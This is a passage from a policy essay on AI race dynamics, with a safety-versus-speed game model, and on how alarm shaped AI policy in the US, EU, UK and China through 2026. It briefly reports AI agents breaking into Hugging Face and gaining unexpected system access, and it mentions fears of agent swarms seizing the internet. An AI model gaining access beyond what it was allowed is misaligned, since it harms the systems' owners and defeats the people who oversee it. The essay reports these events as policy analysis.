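Each team has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

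A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 0.50. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its expected value rises to about 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.505. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, so both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that went down to 0.49 would do slightly worse, with an expected value of about 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499.

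Neither team can now gain by changing its level of safety unless the other team changes too, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed safe, even though neither made an error of reasoning.

Halving the enmity removes the danger in this example. With *e* = 0.5, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 gains nothing, because it no longer minds losing enough to accept the extra risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

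| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in all three columns. It falls when capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. Doubling *µ* to 2 lowers the 67% in the last column to 42%.

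Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The stronger team then always wins, but the size of its lead determines how careful it can be. At enmity 1, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of only 0.1. Two randomly chosen capabilities differ by a third on average, so the average safety level is one-third and the average risk is two-thirds.

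This does not necessarily contradict Belfield's advice to find out what a rival is doing, because every team in the model is racing, whereas Belfield wants governments to check whether there is a race at all. A team that discovers it has no rival has no reason to cut its precautions. If a rival is close behind, knowing this may make both sides more reckless.

The model is highly simplified. It assumes that there is a single prize, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams can't make binding agreements. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, although a real team in a hurry might underestimate it. Still, the model shows a cause of bad decisions that would remain even if everyone were calm. In the model, race framing matters mainly through its effect on enmity. If leaders persuade two uninformed teams that a rival's victory would be as bad as a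 catastrophe, when it would really be half as bad, they raise the risk from zero to 50%.

### Rivalry inside an organisation

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that threatened people and organisations take in less information and concentrate control among fewer people, and that both changes push them towards the response they know best. They called this threat rigidity.

According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a group that blames an outside enemy for a threat and expects to win rallies round its leaders and plays down dissent. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, its unity breaks down and control loosens. A race is usually an outside threat that people think they can beat, so the theory predicts conformity. That fits Los Alamos, where only one scientist left. The theory fits the programmes themselves less well,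 because it predicts that threatened groups fall back on familiar routines, and building an atomic bomb was not one.

Staw and his co-authors acknowledged that rigidity isn't always harmful, since an old response may be the right one when conditions change only a little. They drew on earlier studies instead of collecting new data, and much of their evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

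Later researchers popularised threat-rigidity theory without testing it very carefully. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed more than four decades of this work in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) and found that much of it departed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. They ask researchers to establish which kinds of threat produce rigidity, and under what conditions. Until someone does, the number of papers citing the theory is poor evidence that rivalry makes organisations make worse decisions.

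Companies under intense competition do not always narrow their thinking. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and the arrival of IBM were transforming their industry. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each firm's top management team and reconstructed one or two major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or change strategy. Four firms took six weeks to four months over each decision, while the other four took six to 18 months.

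The fast firms used more information than the slow ones and generally considered more options. The information they used was current. Their executives checked orders, cash, engineering progress and competitors' moves every day or week, whereas one of the slow firms spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

The fast firms also compared several options at once. A company that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed money and considered a partnership, a share offering, bank loans and venture capital. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly signed with the second choice, and the whole decision took three months. At a slow firm, executives spent nine months on one product idea. When it collapsed, they needed another five months to find an alternative. Comparing options side by side showed their weaknesses sooner and kept anyone from becoming too attached to one.

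Eisenhardt links fast decisions of this kind to better company performance. But she studied only eight firms, and success could easily have led to the fast decisions, since a successful company can afford better data and more experienced advisers. She also derived her propositions from the same firms she used to support them. And a bad product mostly hurts the company that makes it, whereas the teams in the race model can cause a disaster for everyone. Even so, the study is a useful counterexample to the idea that a government or company must look at fewer options to decide quickly. The fast firms had daily information on what competitors were doing, which is close to what American officials lacked in 1942 and 1958.

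### "Whoever wins"

American officials have often described AI as a race with China. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems because "speed wins". He added that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where a system does not behave as people want. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz cited the race to argue against burdening AI companies with regulation.

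President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). "Super intelligence" was his new name for all AI. He also claimed a large lead over China (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He said that "we have to be careful", but rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

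In the race model's terms, Vance's warning means that enmity should be close to 1. Hegseth at least compares the two risks openly in his order, though he gives no reason to think that delay is the larger one. Trump's claim of a large lead weakens the argument for haste, because a country that is far ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead than one whose rival is about to overtake it.

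Officials have also used the idea of an AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. President Biden's officials used it to justify strict limits on selling China advanced chips, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks used it to argue for spreading American technology as widely as possible, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Officials who agree that they are in a race can therefore still disagree about what winning means and which policies to adopt.

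Companies have also found the fear of losing a race useful. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its advice on the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for new data centres and looser copyright rules. A company that benefits from such a warning may still be right, but officials should check the warning against other evidence.

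### Is China in the race?

In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and its leaders had not made it a national target when the essay was written. The government mainly wants factories, hospitals and other businesses to adopt AI, to help an economy that can no longer depend on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it.

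There are also signs of Chinese interest in safety. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched, with government support, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Race talk in Washington may weaken that interest. After the American AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said it had become much harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

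Belfield suggested several signs that a rival has started a crash programme: leading researchers may stop publishing, computing power may move to a few places, and government spending may jump. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which would probably be necessary for a state project to build AGI. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and in the five-year plan published in March 2026 the government says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. Transformer's article is based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write, so the two sources are not independent.

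The best argument that the competition is real holds even without a Chinese Manhattan Project. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that some Chinese models matched the best Western ones in 2024. The companies could therefore reach dangerous capabilities while pursuing ordinary commercial goals. A government with such companies could also quickly decide to start a Manhattan Project, and might hide the decision, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The historian Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, holds that there are two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

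These views are compatible, because China can be a serious competitor in commercial and military AI without trying to build AGI before anyone else. Ordinary competition gives the United States good reasons to invest, protect its secrets and watch Chinese laboratories closely. It is a much weaker reason to skip safety tests, which makes sense only if the United States would otherwise suffer an irreversible loss. Public evidence through early 2026 did not show that China was racing to build AGI first. That evidence is better than what Roosevelt had in 1941, though China can keep secrets.

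### What AI companies did under competition

For American AI companies, other American companies are more immediate rivals than China. Americans in general would lose little if Google built a successful product before OpenAI did, but OpenAI's investors could lose a fortune. A company may therefore act as if enmity were high even when the public has almost no stake in which company wins.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. Testers had months for GPT-4 in 2023. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, because a company that releases models more often needs faster tests whether or not it faces close competition. The shorter schedule is well supported,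 but the evidence that competition caused it comes mostly from unnamed insiders.

OpenAI's policy offers clearer evidence. That month the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks and guards against them. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. The clause permits a limited form of the behavior in the race model, where each team lowers its safety because the other has done so. It shows that OpenAI was prepared to respond this way, but not that it did.

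When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futures Garden's *The AI Race*). This is better evidence of cause than timing alone, because a senior executive named the reason. But it is incomplete, because Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company may also prefer to blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

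AI companies have sometimes been cautious despite competition. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open model, meaning one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model the same day. OpenAI released its own less than four weeks later, so the delay was short, but it came when fear of losing a race would be expected to make the company hurry. Anthropic also acted cautiously in a competitive market when it applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

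By September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology, according to Kovac. The race model predicts both these calls and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. In the two-team example, each team expects 0.50 if both stay safe and 0.25 if both race. Each would therefore accept a rule that also bound its rival, but a team that restrained itself alone would usually lose. Executives may also want rules because smaller competitors would struggle to follow them. Their support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence of how careful their companies would be without a rule, but it suggests that a government willing to write one would meet less resistance than the race story implies.

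## What alarm has done to AI policy since 2023

For alarm about AI to change policy, a frightening message has to move people, and a government then has to do something it would not otherwise have done. Researchers have tested the first step in experiments. The only evidence on the second is the record of what governments did, in which the effects of alarm are hard to separate from those of new information and commercial pressure.

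### Do frightening messages persuade?

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger and recommends a way to avoid it, such as a poster about lung cancer that urges smokers to quit. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the typical person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if fear appeals had no effect.

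Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could do something effective about the danger, and when they presented it as both serious and likely to affect the reader. They also worked better for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than for a habit such as exercising. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The data did not support some psychologists' expectation, similar to the inverted-U theory of stress, that very frightening messages would make people turn away.

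Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear itself. The rest show that frightening messages persuade people, but not that people have to feel afraid to be persuaded. A skilful fear appeal might also win support for a useless measure as easily as a useful one, so persuasion isn't the same as good judgement.

### Which AI harms move people

Fear appeals are more effective when people can act on them, but a reader who believes a warning of human extinction can do very little alone.

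In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, reported a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index appears to be relative to the strongest theme, because the top score is exactly 100, so 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support such projects, also planned an American version of the trial.

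*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which extinction was again the weakest theme. The strongest themes were jobs and children, which differs from the earlier study, possibly because the two studies tested different themes on different people.

This counts against the claim that talk of extinction has stirred up the public. Extinction moved people least, although probability neglect should make it the most powerful theme, since no outcome is worse. People may have discounted it as unlikely, or not known what to do about it. These experiments can't separate the two explanations because they measured whether people were willing to act, not whether they thought the danger was real.

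Warnings about extinction may persuade politicians more than voters. ControlAI, a campaign group, began briefing British parliamentarians about extinction risk in December 2024 and asking them to publicly support binding rules. By May 2026, it reported that 125 had agreed. Research on fear appeals recommends aiming them at people who can act on the danger, as parliamentarians can. But ControlAI did not brief a comparison group about other harms, and Parliament is still far from passing a law.

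### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril and other critics of the AI industry believe that talk of distant catastrophes draws attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments, one of which included British as well as American participants. Some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

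In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated how much present harms would matter 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop. People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

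The critics are therefore probably wrong about the public, at least after a single reading. Their argument about governments is harder to test this way, because a person can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff. We have to look at what legislators did to judge whether concern about extinction took up time they would have spent on present harms.

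*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that people who warn of extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and scholars who focus on its present harms all tend to treat AI's course as fixed, which narrows the policies that seem worth considering. The first group is drawn to central control and the second rejects regulation, while some in the third see reform as futile. On this account, optimism can narrow a discussion as much as fear. But the paper analyses one text from each camp, so it shows how the arguments are built but not how much they influenced any law.

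### From a pause letter to an executive order

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and calling on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

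The letter and the warnings that followed may still have had an effect, and the best evidence is a shift in British policy. On 29 March the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for now. Ten weeks later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. It met at Bletchley Park in November, when Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models. A *Nature* editorial that summer criticised "fearmongering narratives". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, notes that by then people had discussed extinction in the White House and Downing Street.

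The same ministers were dealing with the same technology in March and June, so comparing the two months avoids some of the usual problems with comparing crises and calm periods. But fear was not their only reason to act. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the people who build a product say it could be that dangerous, officials should raise their estimate of the danger somewhat, even after allowing for the builders' commercial interests. The response was also mild. The summit's declaration committed 28 countries and the European Union to cooperate but set no binding rules.

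The United States moved at a similar speed. On 21 July, four months after the letter, seven companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks and find ways to label AI-generated content. Eight more joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Officials directly settled the terms with the companies, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

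President Biden's executive order of 30 October went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government when they were training models above a very high threshold of computing power and report their safety test results. This matches Floyd's description of democracies as now handling threats by applying existing emergency powers to new problems. Fear prompted by a film may also have contributed. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that while at Camp David the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and that it gave him plenty more to worry about.

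Even so, the order also dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and fraud. That is some evidence against the theory that fear of catastrophe distracts policymakers from other problems, since extinction was high on the agenda.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but not completed it. The emergency power was as easy to remove as it had been to create, since each took only a president's signature. This is the opposite of what the ratchet thesis predicts. The institute that the department had set up to test models survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its survival is closer to Higgs's account of why agencies last.

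### California tries twice

California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, followed the alarm of 2023 but no particular incident. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster.

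California legislators did not rush SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. It went through committees in both houses for more than six months, and amendments removed a proposed state regulator and criminal penalties. Both houses passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it would regulate models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not reject early action as such, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

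Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It does not require audits or a way to shut models down.

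The two bills are close to a real example of choosing between acting now and deliberating longer. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the veto delayed regulation by a year. The delay gave California time for an expert report and a law that Anthropic endorsed and the industry opposed less. No known AI disaster of the kind the bills addressed happened in that year. Anyone who thinks audits and shutdown controls are essential will still consider the outcome worse, and the companies' lobbying may explain SB 53's weaker terms better than the extra deliberation does.

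### Europe's late rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in calm conditions and after a public consultation. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. A system for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, for example, would be high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

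The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 exposed this gap. National governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose AI that year, so the idea did not come from the panic, but the pause letter probably helped it advance. In April 2023, less than four weeks after the letter, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act said they shared some of the letter's concerns and promised rules tailored to powerful models. Parliament included such rules in its position that June.

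That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the general-purpose rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European AI companies. Tired negotiators agreed on the rules' final form in December 2023, against a political deadline and after more than 36 hours of talks. The rules were therefore the most hurried part of the Act, and the Commission's 2021 assessment of the original proposal's likely costs had not covered them.

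The EU did not apply the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with the same haste. They started on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and include technical documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, tests for severe risks. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft a code of practice on how to comply, which came out more than two months late. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

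Meanwhile, the older and more carefully prepared part of the Act, its rules for high-risk uses, was delayed. The rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In 2026 lawmakers delayed the rules and cut them back.

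This sequence partly supports Kayser-Bril's argument, since Europe kept its rules on severe future risks and postponed many of its rules on present harms. But the focus on future risks may not have caused the delay. The postponed high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses, while the strictest general-purpose rules affect a handful of AI companies, so the ordinary businesses had much more to gain from a delay and more allies in national governments.

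Europe's fastest binding measure relied on a different law. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a leak of users' information and the lack of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, made changes, and restored it four weeks later. Like the Berlin airlift, the order was an interim step, and it was easy to reverse.

### The two American alarms of 2026

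Trump's first substantial order on AI safety followed Anthropic's April 2026 launch of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking and frightened security officials. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with several companies to test their models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. The White House shelved one draft of a broader order after officials and companies objected that it might slow innovation. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump then postponed a signing ceremony because he thought a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed the order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement.

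The order invited companies to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land (2026) says the new arrangement closely mirrored the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. The two orders had similar aims, but Biden's required companies to report their own tests, while Trump's asked them to give officials early access voluntarily.

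Two months from trigger to order is fast, but the shelved draft shows that the administration did not simply adopt the first measure available. The consultation was narrow, however. Industry's objections reached the White House in time to change the text, while outsiders could not read the details of the testing system. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups were still asking Trump to publish those details. Secrecy may be justified for particular tests, since companies could train their models to pass them, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who gets access to a model and for how long.

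The second wave of alarm built up over the summer after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. The next day Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

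On 14 September Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had earlier temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

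Trump's reply was also alarmist. Vermeule's idea of a libertarian panic fits a president who describes calls for oversight as a sick conspiracy. Washington heard competing warnings, one about the technology and the other about China and regulation, and counting only the first would understate how much fear there was.

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord created no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According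 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Amodei's essay, published 17 days before the accord, may have contributed to it, but there were other reasons for a deal. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and AI had become a political liability. The companies wanted to reassure the public, and a voluntary accord gave Trump something to announce without accepting the regulation he had just ridiculed.

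The accord had no dates. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, it and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
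| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The controls address the incident that prompted them better than critics of hasty policy might expect. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is the kind of access that happened at Hugging Face. Enforcement is much weaker. Each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, and the deadlines are promises rather than legal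 requirements.

### Three systems, one vocabulary

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) find that the European Union, the United States and China described AI as dangerous in similar words but adopted different measures. If fear determined policy, their measures should have been similar too. Guo and Zhang collected official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025, built networks by linking terms that often appeared within 15 words of each other, and looked for the terms that held each network together.

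In the European texts, the central terms were "high risk" and the steps of product certification, such as conformity assessment. "Safety" was closest to "health". In the American texts, the main term was "risk", tied to separate fields such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese texts centred on *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The closest term to it was "stability", and the most influential terms concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a set of risks to manage in each sector, and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

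They see this as a gap in securitization theory, which explains how something comes to be accepted as a threat but not what institutions do afterwards. Their answer, which resembles Tushnet's account of emergency laws, is that alarm gives governments an opening to act, and they use it to do what they already know how to do. The dates support this, since the European Commission had proposed certifying AI like a product in 2021, before the alarm about chatbots, and China had long controlled online content.

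China was also the quickest to impose binding rules on companies. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, took comments for a month and brought a softer version into force on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Services offered to the public must avoid prohibited content and, in some cases, register their algorithms. The speed probably had more to do with China's existing censorship system and a legislature that does not obstruct the government than with greater fear.

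Some of the study's details are weaker than its general argument. Guo and Zhang say that American "safety" is mainly about robustness and reliability, but their counts imply that each of those words appeared only once in the American texts. One of those texts was Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that their study describes official language, not what regulators enforce.

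They go too far in saying that these differences make coordination structurally impossible through technical adjustment. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed that it had an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos one day before Trump signed the June order. Two governments with different ideas of safety both wanted to examine the same model, and practical agreements of that kind don't require a shared definition of safety.

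### Haste or delay?

| Measure | Main trigger | Time to action | Binding | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Pause letter and public alarm | 4 months | No | Companies could stop at will |
| Biden's order, 2023 | The same | 7 months | In part | Revoked within 15 months |
| SB 1047, 2024 | The same | 17 months to pass | Would have been | Vetoed |
| EU general-purpose rules | ChatGPT | 32 months to take effect | Yes | Needs a new EU law |
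| Trump's order, 2026 | Mythos | 2 months | No | President can revoke it |
| White House accord, 2026 | Hugging Face attack and September warnings | 2 to 3 months | No | Companies can stop at will |

In Europe and the United States, the quick measures were mostly voluntary, and the broad binding ones took years. The exceptions, Italy's order against ChatGPT and the American ban on an Anthropic model, each affected one company for a limited time. Critics of fear worry most about hasty measures that are broad, binding and hard to undo, and none of these measures fully fits that description. Europe's rules for general-purpose models come closest, because negotiators completed them in a hurry and only new legislation can repeal them. But companies then had 20 months to prepare, and the rules mainly require documentation and testing.

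So the record does not support Thierer and his co-authors' fear that alarm would lead to a wave of strict rules that block useful products. There is more evidence for the complaint by Parekh and others that governments are being left behind. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the European duties began, and the Commission could not fine companies until the month after the Hugging Face attack. Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023 but still had no AI law in late 2026.

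The International AI Safety Report's evidence dilemma explains why a government might reasonably wait. But officials may also delay out of fear. Trump delayed the June order, a response to fears about AI, at least partly because he feared losing ground to China.

The theory that talk of extinction serves the industry by replacing regulation with promises also has a mixed record. It fits the White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026 fairly well, but not the United States as a whole. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. That autumn California passed SB 53 and, after reports of harm to teenagers, a law on companion chatbots, so its rules on present and future harms grew together. Congress agreed easily on deepfakes, which also fits the experiments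 on messages, since the harm is concrete, the victims are identifiable and the remedy is clear.

Defenders of alarm expected years of calm discussion to produce few binding rules, and most of those to follow an incident or a scare. They were about half right. The American measures of 2026 came after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, but the AI Act began as ordinary legislation and SB 53 followed an expert report. In those two cases, governments acted on a danger before it caused a disaster, although alarm in 2023 helped both laws somewhat.

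### What nobody can judge yet

Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the alarm. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, for example, which is a reason to doubt that alarm has a large effect in Washington but doesn't rule one out. Suppose such a law had a 20% chance of passing in a calm year and alarm doubled that to 40%. The chance of having no law after four years would then be 13% with alarm (0.6⁴) and 41% without it (0.8⁴).

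It is also too soon to know whether the binding rules work. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the Commission gained the power to fine AI companies four months ago. Even if either law had prevented a serious incident, public evidence of it would be hard to find. The laws' costs are uncertain too. A company that abandons a product because of the rules rarely says so, and one that blames the rules may have had other reasons.

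Whether governments have overreacted or underreacted depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, which we can't infer from the timing of laws. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% will see four years of mostly voluntary measures as reckless, while someone who puts it at one in a million may think that even the documentation requirements cost too much.

The accord will produce some evidence sooner. By the end of January 2027 it should be clear which companies have hired an auditor and set minimum standards. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors find anything and whether any company changes a model as a result, because the signatories have set no date for the audits to finish.
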